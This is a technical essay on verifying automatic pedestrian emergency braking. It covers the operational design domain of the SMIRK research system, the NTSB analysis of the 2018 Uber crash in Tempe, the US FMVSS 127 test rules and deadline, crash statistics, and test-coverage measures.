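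Borg and colleagues used an older taxonomy, which the American road-safety agency NHTSA published in 2018. Its six groups are physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. The choice of taxonomy affects where an attribute is listed more than what the ODD permits.

ISO 34503 allows developers to include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another, for example by permitting rain only at speeds below 50 km/h. It also calls for objective boundaries, such as "up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour" instead of "light rain", which engineers interpret differently. SMIRK's speed limits are objective, but the phrase "open green fields" is not, and read literally it excludes a field of ripe wheat.

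The published description of SMIRK's ODD also contradicts itself. The summary permits no objects except a pedestrian, but the data specification also allows boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders. The developers needed such objects to test for ghost braking, because without them there would be nothing on the road for the detector to mistake for a pedestrian.

ISO wrote its standard mainly for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. SMIRK only assists a driver, so it has no automated driving to hand over when it leaves its ODD. The driver then loses the protection of automatic emergency braking, possibly without knowing it.

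### Why an ODD does not list its situations

Many attributes are continuous. "Daylight" in London includes every height of the sun from the horizon to about 62 degrees. A person 1.75 m tall casts a shadow of 0.9 m when the sun is at its highest, 10 m when it is 10 degrees above the horizon and 20 m at 5 degrees. However many heights testers try, others will remain untested. SMIRK's developers avoided this problem by fixing the sun overhead, which never happens in Sweden, where they work; in Lund, the sun climbs no higher than about 58 degrees, even at midsummer.

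Every taxonomy also leaves attributes out. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that can occur where a car operates. The published summary of SMIRK's ODD, for example, mentions neither bends nor hills, so it permits a pedestrian just beyond the crest of a hill, whom the camera can see only from the waist up. In the notation above, hills belong to u. Developers can move them into a by adding a limit on gradient, but only if they think of hills. *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving* (Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, 2018) gives the unpredictability of the environment as one reason why a system with no internal fault may still not behave as its designers intended.

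Attributes can also interact. A detector may work in low sun or on a wet road, yet fail when low sun reflects off a wet road into the camera. The number of combinations grows so quickly that testers need a systematic way to choose among them, which coverage measures are meant to provide.

Most ODD attributes describe conditions at one moment, but a dangerous encounter takes several seconds. SMIRK's ODD also restricts movement over time, so if someone walks onto the road, sees the car and freezes, the car is no longer in its ODD. The last image before the person stops could be identical to one of a person who keeps walking, so it wouldn't show whether the requirement is about to stop applying.

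As with people lying on the road, the car may not detect that it has left its ODD. ISO says a car needs a fallback manoeuvre when this happens, but its standard sets no requirements for monitoring the domain's attributes. Monitoring some of them relies on the same sensor that is impaired. For example, SMIRK's ODD excludes dirt on the sensors, but a dirty camera lens may produce images that look like haze. Runtime monitors can detect some of these cases.

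### A narrow ODD and a wide one

SMIRK's developers and Gauerhof and colleagues wrote nearly the same "all situations" requirement for very different ODDs.

| | SMIRK | York and Bosch study |
|---|---|---|
| Place | simulated rural road | roads in the UK, with the study set in a town |
| Light | daytime, sun overhead | daylight |
| Weather | clear | variable |
| Top speed | 70 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Other road users | at most one pedestrian | no stated limit |
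| Images | made in a simulator for this ODD | JAAD, a public set of street videos |

The same change of ODD also affected the data requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues asked for images with a "sufficient range" of environmental factors. "Sufficient" leaves open how much is enough, so Borg and colleagues replaced it with "complete" to make the requirement more specific. This was possible because SMIRK's ODD permits only one kind of weather and one position of the sun. Nobody could collect a complete range of images in variable British weather.

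JAAD fell well short of covering the ODD that Gauerhof and colleagues had defined. Its makers recorded it in North America and Eastern Europe, so it shows no British streets and no Pelican crossings, which are common in Britain and let pedestrians stop the traffic by pressing a button. It includes some rain and snow but no fog or sunsets, and the sun's position does not vary. Nobody in the videos runs. Most of the pedestrians are very close to the car, although the detector had to identify people from 50 m away.

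Because most of the videos came from a single location, the detector could have scored well because it had learned the features of a particular street. To assess the "all situations" requirement, Gauerhof and colleagues would have had to film and label much more footage. They suggest filling some gaps with artificial images, for instance by using a neural network to change the weather or light in real scenes. Developers would then have to show that these images are close enough to real ones, since a detector that copes with computer-generated fog may not cope with real fog.

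### Does snow make pedestrians easier to find?

A subset of such data can be misleading. In the study, the detector missed fewer small pedestrians in pictures with snow than in the full set, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it had passed a test in winter weather.

However, the snow in those pictures was on the ground, not falling. Falling snow hides parts of people, lowers contrast and can stick to the windscreen in front of the camera. Snow on the ground does none of this and can improve contrast.

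The benefit isn't consistent either. For people 100–200 pixels tall, the miss rate was higher in snow than in the full set at all three levels of occlusion. When more than 75% of the person was hidden, it was 32.21% compared with 25.72%. The table gives no snow figure for the tallest unoccluded pedestrians, perhaps because there were too few of them.

The two sets of pictures also differed in more than the weather. Snow falls in some places and not in others, so the snowy pictures may show different streets, crowds and clothes. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose snow makes detection harder everywhere, raising the miss rate from 20% to 25% on an open road and from 50% to 55% on a crowded street. If 90% of the pedestrians in snow were on the open road, but only 30% of the others were, the averages would be:

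- in snow: 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 55% = 28%
- without snow: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%

Snow increased the miss rate in both places, yet would seem to reduce it by 13 points. To measure the effect of snow itself, testers would have to compare the same streets with and without snow, ideally with the same people in the same clothes.

### Known and unknown situations

SOTIF, the standard on hazards from systems that work as built, sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. It does not require developers to list every situation.

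| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | developers change the system or its ODD, then test again | developers keep the test results as evidence |
| Unknown | developers search for these and estimate how often the car will meet one | harmless, but nobody can tell them from the hazardous ones until they turn up |

In the process Borg and colleagues describe, a hazardous situation moves from the unknown group to the known group when developers discover it, and they can then deal with it. The aim is to make both groups so small that the remaining risk is acceptable. This goal is weaker than the zero-miss reading of the requirement, but developers might reach it if they can solve the statistical problem of estimating the risk from situations they have never seen.

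"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, though other people may know the situation well. A school crossing guard knows how children behave outside the school, and a road engineer knows where people climb over the barrier. Asking such people is easier than waiting for the car to encounter these situations.

### Narrowing the ODD

Developers can also remove hazardous situations by excluding them from the ODD. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case. They found that even this minimal ODD required a large safety case.

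Narrowing the ODD makes a system easier to verify but also less useful. If daylight, clear weather, rural roads and the absence of other traffic each applied to half of all driving, independently of one another, SMIRK would be inside its ODD for one-sixteenth of the time. The real conditions are not independent, but the calculation illustrates how a few reasonable restrictions can together exclude most driving. Some of them also exclude cases in which people most need protection, such as encounters at night.

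A narrow ODD makes a driverless taxi safer because the taxi can stay in the depot when it snows. Excluding snow from the ODD of an emergency brake doesn't keep the car away from pedestrians, because the driver will drive in the snow anyway. The developers just don't guarantee how the brake will behave in those conditions. If it remains switched on, it can still miss people or brake when nothing is there, and the safety case covers neither failure.

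A narrow ODD is still a sensible starting point. Developers can make a modest claim, support it properly and then widen the ODD one condition at a time, with new tests for each. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK partly so that others could study how to extend an ODD. The objection is strongest against a company that makes broad promises when selling a car but states the narrow ODD only in its technical documents.

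### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 116 m from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

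The car was inside its ODD. Uber allowed testing on premapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), in any lighting and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The car was traveling at just under 45 mph on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting. The software could prevent the operator from switching the system on outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to check conditions such as the weather herself.

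The sensors detected the woman early, when the car was still more than 100 m away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the two |
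| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moves into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It then either predicted that she would stay still or gave her a typical goal for her new category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

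By then, the car could no longer stop within the limits that Uber had set for automatic braking. To avoid violent braking for false alarms, Uber had designed the system to wait one second in such an emergency. If a collision was still unavoidable after that, the system would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

An earlier correct prediction could have saved the pedestrian. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s², with the braking rate increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 72 km/h, the car would have needed about 42 m to stop: 26 m while the braking built up and 16 m at full braking. It was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the collision. Just before that, the software had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle and was predicting that it would continue along the next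 lane.

The NTSB attributes the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to where she crossed, because the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Still, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. The investigators don't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the bicycle, which changed the woman's outline and made an incorrect classification plausible.

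In SOTIF's terms, people crossing away from a crossing were closer to a known hazard that nobody had dealt with than to an unknown situation. The city had put up four signs on the central reservation telling people to use the crossing, next to a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. At investigators' request, the city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on about 150 m of road without a pavement, although a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk from its system's limitations.

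Experience on the route hadn't revealed the problem either. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and the area had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. But the number of trips doesn't measure how often the system had to handle a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been watching a television programme on her phone, and had she been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The investigators listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The crash shows that a car can be within every stated limit of its ODD and still meet a situation its designers had not provided for, though given the other causes, it doesn't show that poor classification alone kills people.

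The Volvo also had its own pedestrian emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is weak evidence that the real detector would have recognised her in the dark. Volvo's system also worked for pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

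After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. The city replaced the brick pattern with rocks.

### Can an ODD include assumptions about pedestrians?

Two years after the Tempe crash, Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that pedestrians would cross the road only at the crossing. They did this to simplify their example, and no car depended on the example. They cautiously treated everyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross, but the woman struck in Tempe would still have been far outside the area their requirement covers.

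The assumption differs from an ordinary ODD condition such as daylight because a company can stop its cars from driving at night but can't stop other people from stepping off the pavement. If someone does, the company could argue that the car has left its ODD and the requirement no longer applies. But this exclusion has the same weakness as SMIRK's exclusion of people lying on the road, because the car can respond to leaving its ODD only if it has already detected the person.

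Developers can replace such an assumption with a condition that the car can check, for example by limiting the car to mapped roads with a fence along the pavement. They still need to estimate how often people climb over the fence. Without such a condition, they have to require the detector to find people anywhere on the road, as SMIRK's developers did.

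## Official tests: fixed dummies and fixed scenarios

A requirement such as SMIRK's covers every pedestrian the car may meet in its ODD. Regulators and rating organisations test a much narrower set of cases. Their procedures specify a dummy, a path, a range of speeds and a light level, and a car passes or fails on those alone. A pass is direct evidence only about the specified cases. A wider conclusion requires a reason to think the car responds to untested pedestrians as it does to the tested ones.

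Some of these tests are legal minimums, and a manufacturer can't sell a car that fails them. The EU's minimums for pedestrian emergency braking are in UN Regulation 152. Other tests, such as Euro NCAP's, only inform buyers, and a car that does badly in them loses points but can still be sold. The United States has a rating programme called NCAP and a legal standard, FMVSS 127, which manufacturers don't have to meet yet.

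### What FMVSS 127 demands

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, issued the standard in May 2024 as a final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. It applies to vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. The rule sets a general requirement that the car brake automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and a specific requirement that it not touch the dummy in a series of track tests.

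The general demand looks a little like SMIRK's "all situations" requirement, since it refers to "a pedestrian" and not to a dummy. But it calls only for braking, not for avoiding the collision. NHTSA first proposed applying it at any speed above 10 km/h. After hearing from manufacturers and others, the agency capped it at 73 km/h for pedestrians and limited it to the environmental conditions of the track tests.

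The pedestrian part of the rule applies only up to a maximum speed, which leaves out many deaths. In 2019, about 70% of the pedestrians killed by the front of a car or light truck died on roads with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) or less. The limit was unknown for about 3%, so roughly 27% died on roads with higher limits, where a car travelling at the limit would be above the rule's maximum.

The environmental conditions leave gaps too, especially in the lighting.

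| Light | In the pedestrian tests? |
|---|---|
| Daylight of at least 2,000 lux, about the minimum on an overcast day | yes |
| Sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction | no |
| Twilight and street lighting, between 0.2 and 2,000 lux | no |
| Darkness of at most 0.2 lux, with dipped or full headlights | yes |

NHTSA excludes low sun from its tests because the glare can cause "sensor anomalies" that make results hard to repeat. That is a good reason to leave it out of a test, but the anomalies are worrying for pedestrian safety. If the same car sometimes stops and sometimes doesn't when it drives into a low sun, a robustness requirement should cover that condition.

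### Does passing in the dark mean passing under street lights?

Several companies asked NHTSA to add street lighting to the night tests. Hyundai's American technical centre argued that 0.2 lux is extremely dark for a town and that 82% of pedestrian deaths happen in urban areas. The companies added that street lights would make the tests match Euro NCAP's. The motoring club AAA, however, asked the agency not to allow tests under artificially bright overhead lighting.

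NHTSA agreed that 0.2 lux may not represent a town at night but kept the test as it was. It reasoned that a system that copes with the most challenging light will also perform well on roads with more of it. This relies on the unstated premise that more light never makes detection worse. The premise is plausible when a camera has too little light, but light also changes the contrast between a person and the background, as well as the shadows and reflections in the picture. In the IIHS clothing tests, one car slowed slightly less for a dummy in white under street lighting than on an unlit road. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the premise still needs evidence, and NHTSA could have gathered some with a few runs under street lights.

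NHTSA had stronger reasons for insisting on dipped headlights. Some commenters wanted to test with adaptive headlights, which switch between full and dipped beam automatically. The agency replied that not every car has them and that drivers may leave them off. It cited IIHS observations in which only 18% of 3,200 vehicles with no other traffic nearby had their full beams on. At one unlit urban site, the share was below 1%.

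The headlights made a great difference when NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023 in the dark.

| Pedestrian dummy | Cars that passed with full beam | Cars that passed with dipped beam |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing still | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Moving along the car's path | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Over the three scenarios, the six cars passed 15 of 18 combinations of car and scenario with full beam and 8 of 18 with dipped beam, so testing only with full beam would have made them look much better. The results also varied with the dummy's movement. With dipped beam, four cars stopped for a crossing pedestrian but only one stopped for a pedestrian moving along the car's path, a difference that the crossing test alone could not have predicted.

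NHTSA's criterion is strict, since any contact is a failure. In that last scenario, with dipped headlights, a Toyota Corolla avoided the dummy in two runs and touched it at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. A collision at that speed is far better for a real pedestrian than one at full speed, but both count as failures.

### How exact a fixed test has to be

A test has to give the same result whoever runs it, so the procedure must fix details that a requirement leaves out. In one American scenario, a child dummy runs into the road from the right, from in front of two parked dummy cars. The cars stand one behind the other, a metre to the side of the approaching vehicle. NHTSA's first draft omitted the distance between the child and the farther parked car. Porsche and Volkswagen objected that this distance determines how much of the child is visible from the approaching vehicle. The final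 rule sets the distance at one metre, with a tolerance of 10 cm. The description still contained a mistake, which NHTSA corrected in its November 2024 amendments.

The geometry of the scenario limits the time the detector has. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide approaches at 40 km/h and a child runs into its path at 2 m/s. The child emerges from behind the parked cars 1.9 m from the middle of the car's path and reaches the middle 0.95 seconds later. If the car would hit the child there, it is about 10.6 m away when the child emerges, and it needs 7.7 m to stop at 8 m/s². That leaves 2.9 m, or about a quarter of a second, to recognise the child and apply the brakes. A pass at a known speed therefore has a definite meaning, unlike a general claim that the system "works for children".

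NHTSA also had to decide where across the front of the car the dummy should be hit if the brakes fail. Fiat Chrysler suggested placing it at a fixed position in a standard lane. NHTSA rejected this because a Fiat 500 might miss a dummy placed where a large pickup would hit it. The rule instead uses overlap, a percentage of the car's width, with a tolerance of 15 cm. Bosch had suggested a tolerance of an eighth of the car's width, about 22 cm on an average vehicle. Test positions at 25% and 50% overlap are about 44 cm apart on such a vehicle, so two errors of 22 cm in opposite directions could make them coincide, while two errors of 15 cm would still leave them about 14 cm apart.

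NHTSA's early research used a real Honda Accord and Toyota Highlander as the parked cars that hide the child, but the official test uses soft imitations. Fiat Chrysler asked whether results with the imitations would match those with real cars. NHTSA repeated the test with real cars and two makes of imitation and found no appreciable difference. This is the right kind of evidence for a substitute, but it covers only the parked cars. Showing that the child dummy can stand in for children would require a similar comparison with many kinds of real children, and testers cannot drive cars at children. Recorded street images could provide part of that comparison, because testers can run the same detector on images of people and dummies and compare its confidence at similar pixel heights.

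### Ghost braking gets two tests

A car could pass every pedestrian test by braking for anything that stands upright, so the rule also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles. Both tests take place in daylight, with and without the driver braking. The system fails if its peak added deceleration exceeds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²).

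Volkswagen thought the two tests for false braking had no real-world relevance. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted a third test, at a railway crossing. NHTSA kept only the original two, while conceding that they are "by no means comprehensive" and can't eliminate false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American trucking magazine, reports lorry drivers' complaints of false braking triggered by things the tests omit, such as the shadow of a bridge and guardrails on a bend. The standard doesn't cover heavy lorries, but cars encounter the same shadows and guardrails.

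The agency can act on behaviour outside the listed tests. It warns that a vehicle with excessive false activations may have a safety-related defect, so passing the two tests doesn't protect a manufacturer whose cars brake for shadows on real roads. But the agency acts after drivers have reported the problem, while a safety case is supposed to identify it before the car goes on sale.

### The American deadline

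The 2024 rule gave large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones another year. In January 2025, the carmakers' trade association asked a federal appeals court to review it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the American law firm Nelson Mullins, says the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reconsiders the standard.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final version. The title of the announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly suggests that the matter is settled. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds, and NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and on whether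 manufacturers can meet the standard.

NHTSA attributes the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024, it expected most cars to comply after a software update and only 5% to need an additional radar. But preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that emergency braking systems still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't separate results for pedestrians from those for vehicles. Still, if manufacturers need seven years to pass a short list of tests they know in advance, a promise to detect pedestrians in "all situations" deserves considerable suspicion.

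Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group finds the delay especially odd because the same government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. American buyers will also wait longer for comparative results, because NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to the rating programme from model year 2026 to 2027.

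### Why regulators fix their tests

American law requires vehicle standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Manufacturers certify their own cars, and they may not sell a car that they can't certify. If a rule required cars to recognize pedestrians "irrespective of appearance", a manufacturer could not honestly certify any car, because it could not check the claim. Two laboratories could also reach different conclusions about the same car and both be right, if they had tested it with different clothing.

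A published procedure also lets a regulator raise the standard step by step. By 2022, about 90% of new light vehicles in the United States had automatic emergency braking, thanks to a voluntary agreement between 20 manufacturers and the authorities. But the agreement covered only low speeds and collisions with other vehicles, while most deaths occur above 40 km/h. NHTSA could identify these gaps and write tests for them. The agency estimates that the new standard will cost $354 million a year and save at least 362 lives a year, including people in cars as well as pedestrians.

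The weakness of a published test is that engineers know its conditions beforehand, so they can train the detector on images of the official dummy and adjust the braking for the listed speeds. This can happen without cheating, because a team with a limited budget will naturally fix the failures that keep its car off the market before those that no test would reveal.

Direct evidence that manufacturers tune their systems to the dummy is scarce, because they don't publish their training data. ADAC's and IIHS's results are consistent with such tuning, since several cars that stopped for a dummy in ordinary clothes failed when the testers added reflective material. But reflectors could also be difficult for another reason, such as overexposure in the camera. A regulator could distinguish the two explanations by building a dummy with the same size and shape as the official one but a different face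 and ordinary clothes of a different cut and colour. If a car did much worse with the new dummy under the same conditions, tuning would be the likely cause.

Regulators could also keep the procedure fixed but vary the cases. They could publish a list of, say, 50 outfits, four postures and six light levels, and draw the combinations for each car by lot after the manufacturer has submitted it. The track, speeds and pass mark would stay the same. One car might get an easier draw than another, and a single failure would be weaker grounds for banning a model. But the manufacturer would have a reason to make the detector work for all 1,200 combinations, since it could not know which ones would be drawn.

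### What crash statistics can add

Crash statistics don't depend on dummies or a choice of test scenarios, because they count collisions with real people. Researchers compare cars with and without the system and estimate how many collisions it prevented. In a 2022 study that NHTSA cites, IIHS estimated that the system reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%.

The benefit is very uneven, however, because IIHS found a negligible effect on dark roads. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths and about half of pedestrian injuries happen in the dark, so a 26% reduction in crashes can mean a much smaller reduction in deaths. If half of all pedestrian crashes happen in the dark and the system prevents none of them, it must prevent 52% of daylight crashes to reach 26% overall. If it prevents the same share of fatal crashes as of other crashes in daylight, it prevents 52% of the 23% of deaths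 that happen then, or about 12% of all deaths. The real figure may be higher, because many dark streets have lighting and the system may work there.

A good average can't show robustness across pedestrians either, because, like an average miss rate, it can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose the system prevents 27% of crashes with most people but none with wheelchair users, people in reflective workwear and a few other groups. If those groups together accounted for 7% of crashes, the overall reduction would be 25.1%, still within the range that IIHS reported. To find the difference, researchers would need crash records that state each person's clothing, height and whether they were standing, with enough crashes in each group to compare. A 27% reduction also leaves 73% of the crashes, and the total doesn't show whether the system failed to recognise those pedestrians or recognised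 them too late to stop.

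## Coverage measures and what they count

Official tests check a short list of cases, and developers usually test many more. They still can't test every situation in an ODD, so they define a finite set of cases and report what share of it they have tested. This share is the coverage:

coverage = cases tested / cases in the defined set

Testers choose the list of cases that coverage is measured against, so a coverage figure means little without that list. Coverage of 100% shows only that they tested every case on it. Failed tests also count toward coverage, so a detector that fails every test has the same coverage as one that passes them all.

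SMIRK's system tests, which use the whole simulated car, show how much a coverage figure depends on its denominator. Borg and colleagues varied six dimensions and divided each into classes.

| Dimension | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 5 m left, centre of the road, 5 m right | 3 |
| Distance ahead | under 25 m, 25–50 m, over 50 m | 3 |
| Figure | four adults in office or casual clothes, a child, a construction worker | 6 |
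| Pedestrian's speed | 0, 1 or 3 m/s | 3 |
| Direction | towards the car, diagonally towards it, straight across, diagonally away, away | 5 |
| Car's speed | under 10, 10–15 or 15–20 m/s | 3 |

They then listed 25 scenarios, whose coverage could be 100%, 82% or 1%.

| What the denominator counts | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classes | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Pairs of classes from different dimensions | 216 | 178 | 82% |
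| Complete combinations | 2,430 | 25 | 1% |

### Slices and full grids

Slice coverage is the share of listed slices that appear in the test data. Besides the complete set, Borg and colleagues list eight slices for testing the detector: near, far, running, walking, touching the edge, male, female and children. The verification images include all eight. The internal test images contain no children, so their slice coverage is seven out of eight.

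The measure counts only the slices on the list, which does not include standing pedestrians. Each slice also covers only one property, so a detector that does well on children and on runners may still miss running children, who are a small part of both slices. SMIRK's testers could have scored running children separately without making new images.

A full grid solves this problem by combining every class with every class of the other dimensions. Each combination is a cell, and the number of cells is the product of the class counts:

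3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430

Adding four kinds of weather would raise the number of cells from 2,430 to 9,720. On a test track, 2,430 runs at ten minutes each would take about 50 eight-hour days. But SMIRK runs in a simulator, where the same runs at half a minute each would take only 20 hours, so its developers could probably have tested every possible cell. Even then, the grid would have missed anything that isn't one of its dimensions, such as a hill or a person's arm movements.

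### Pairs and larger combinations

Pairwise coverage is an alternative that requires fewer scenarios. Its denominator contains every pair of classes from two different dimensions, such as "child" with "over 50 m". Testers who rely on it assume that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. A scenario with six dimensions covers 15 pairs, so a small set of scenarios can cover every pair. Programs such as genpairs, which the University of Oregon documents online, search for such a set and let users add constraints.

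This approach can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. A detector might find running children, children at the edge of the picture and adults running at the edge, but miss a child running at the edge. SMIRK's dimensions give 1,062 combinations of three classes, and covering them would take at least 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 scenarios. Combinations of any size also leave out changes over time. A test set may include darkness and bright sun but not the moment when a car leaves a tunnel.

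### SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios

Borg and colleagues report that their 25 scenarios provide complete pairwise coverage. That is impossible, because six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario shows one figure moving in one direction. The published list covers 21 of the 30.

| Direction | Figures tested |
|---|---|
| Towards the car | 1 of 6 |
| Diagonally towards it | 6 of 6 |
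| Straight across | 6 of 6 |
| Diagonally away | 6 of 6 |
| Away from the car | 2 of 6 |

The list covers 178 of the 216 pairs across all six dimensions. Two entries are blank and one is a misprint, but filling in or correcting these three could raise the total to at most 182.

The developers chose distances and speeds so that the car would hit the pedestrian unless it braked, which explains six of the 38 missing pairs. Someone 5 m to the side who stands still or walks parallel to the road never gets in the car's way. This constraint explains none of the nine missing pairs of figure and direction, because any figure can walk along the middle of the road. The developers give no other constraint on the front page of RISE's code repository. They may have generated a complete list and then deleted the scenarios that could not end in a collision, which would have removed many people walking towards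 or away from the car.

The tests for ghost braking have a more serious gap. Borg and colleagues list 13 of 324 possible scenarios with a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, and again report pairwise coverage. Their dimensions include objects that start on the road and objects that don't move, yet in all 13 scenarios the object starts at the side and crosses. SMIRK did not brake in any of these scenarios, but they do not include a cone standing in the lane, which a driver is far more likely to meet than a cone crossing the road.

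The runs don't seem to match the plan either. In 13 of the 24 pedestrian runs with a legible planned speed, the car's recorded starting speed was outside the planned speed class. One run planned for 15–20 m/s started at 3.7 m/s. In two runs that should have started with the pedestrian less than 25 m ahead, the car never came closer than 32 m. Either the runs departed from the plan or the two published tables number the runs differently, so the figure of 178 pairs describes the plan but may not describe the tests.

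### Recognised at once but still hit

SMIRK braked without measurable delay in all 25 runs, but two still ended in a collision. In one, a person started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h). The car hit them at 15.99 m/s. In the other, the person started 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

No car could have avoided the runner with ordinary brakes. Braking at 8 m/s², a car would have needed 16 m and two seconds to stop, while the runner covered another 6 m towards it. Braking from the start would still have cut the impact speed to about 3.4 m/s, but SMIRK's car lost almost no speed. Borg and colleagues do not explain why. They measured the delay from the moment the radar first reported a time to collision below four seconds, so the measured delay would be zero even if the radar responded late.

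Both collisions count as passes because the test cases require only that SMIRK start to brake. This criterion is reasonable for the detector, which can't do more than recognise people in time, but passing is not evidence that the car avoids collisions.

A set of tests can cover recognition well without covering collisions well. Recognition depends mostly on what the camera sees, so figure, direction and distance are useful dimensions. Whether the car stops in time depends on the exact gap, the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the road's grip. SMIRK's grid has only three classes each for distance and speed, and none for grip. One cell combines "under 25 m" with "15–20 m/s". It includes a person 24 m ahead of a car at 15 m/s, which can stop in 14 m, and a person 5 m ahead of a car at 20 m/s, which needs 25 m to stop.

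### Situation coverage

SMIRK's testers built their grid from the system's requirements. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed starting from an autonomous robot's surroundings instead. They argue that other measures miss what the designers overlooked. If the designers never considered snow, running every line of the program and testing every requirement won't reveal the omission. In one of their invented examples, a delivery robot leaves an icy road to avoid a pile-up, treats the snow beside the road as grass and skids towards a group of children.

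The worked example has 15 shapes of road junction and four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If the robot has to meet each shape and each kind of road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If it has to meet every kind of road user at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. Suppose a tester runs 15 simulations, one for each shape, with one kind of road user in each and all four kinds included across the set. Coverage is 100% by the first count and 25% by the second.

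Testers also have to decide when to count a situation as covered. Ahead-of-run coverage uses the starting conditions, so a lorry anywhere on the map counts as a meeting with a lorry. In-run coverage counts the meeting only if it happens during the simulation. Alexander and colleagues consider in-run coverage more powerful but harder to achieve. For SMIRK, it would mean counting the speeds and distances the simulator recorded, which would show whether the runs followed the plan.

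Even in-run coverage can miss the dangerous case. In the York example, a robot car that doesn't allow for a lorry's length may collide with one at a junction, but only if both turn at the same moment. Alexander and colleagues concede that a tester could tick all 60 boxes without this happening. They recommend situation coverage only in combination with other measures. They cite as a precedent a coverage rule in DO-178C, the standard for aviation software. They call the rationale for trusting that rule "extremely flimsy" but think the rule is justifiable as part of a larger safety effort.

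### Coverage of a scenario database

An expert-written list may include rare situations and omit common ones. Testers can instead take the denominator from records of traffic or crashes. For example, Foretellix, which makes test software for automated vehicles, says its software searches recorded drives and simulations for a given scenario, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic at traffic lights. The software extracts the same measurements from both sources, then generates new tests to fill the gaps.

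Coverage can also be measured as a share of recorded accidents. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) reports that Euro NCAP's crossing scenarios of the time covered about 75% of pedestrian accidents, meaning that those accidents resembled one of the scenarios. A car that passed the tests would not necessarily have prevented them, because each scenario defined only one collision point, while real collisions vary.

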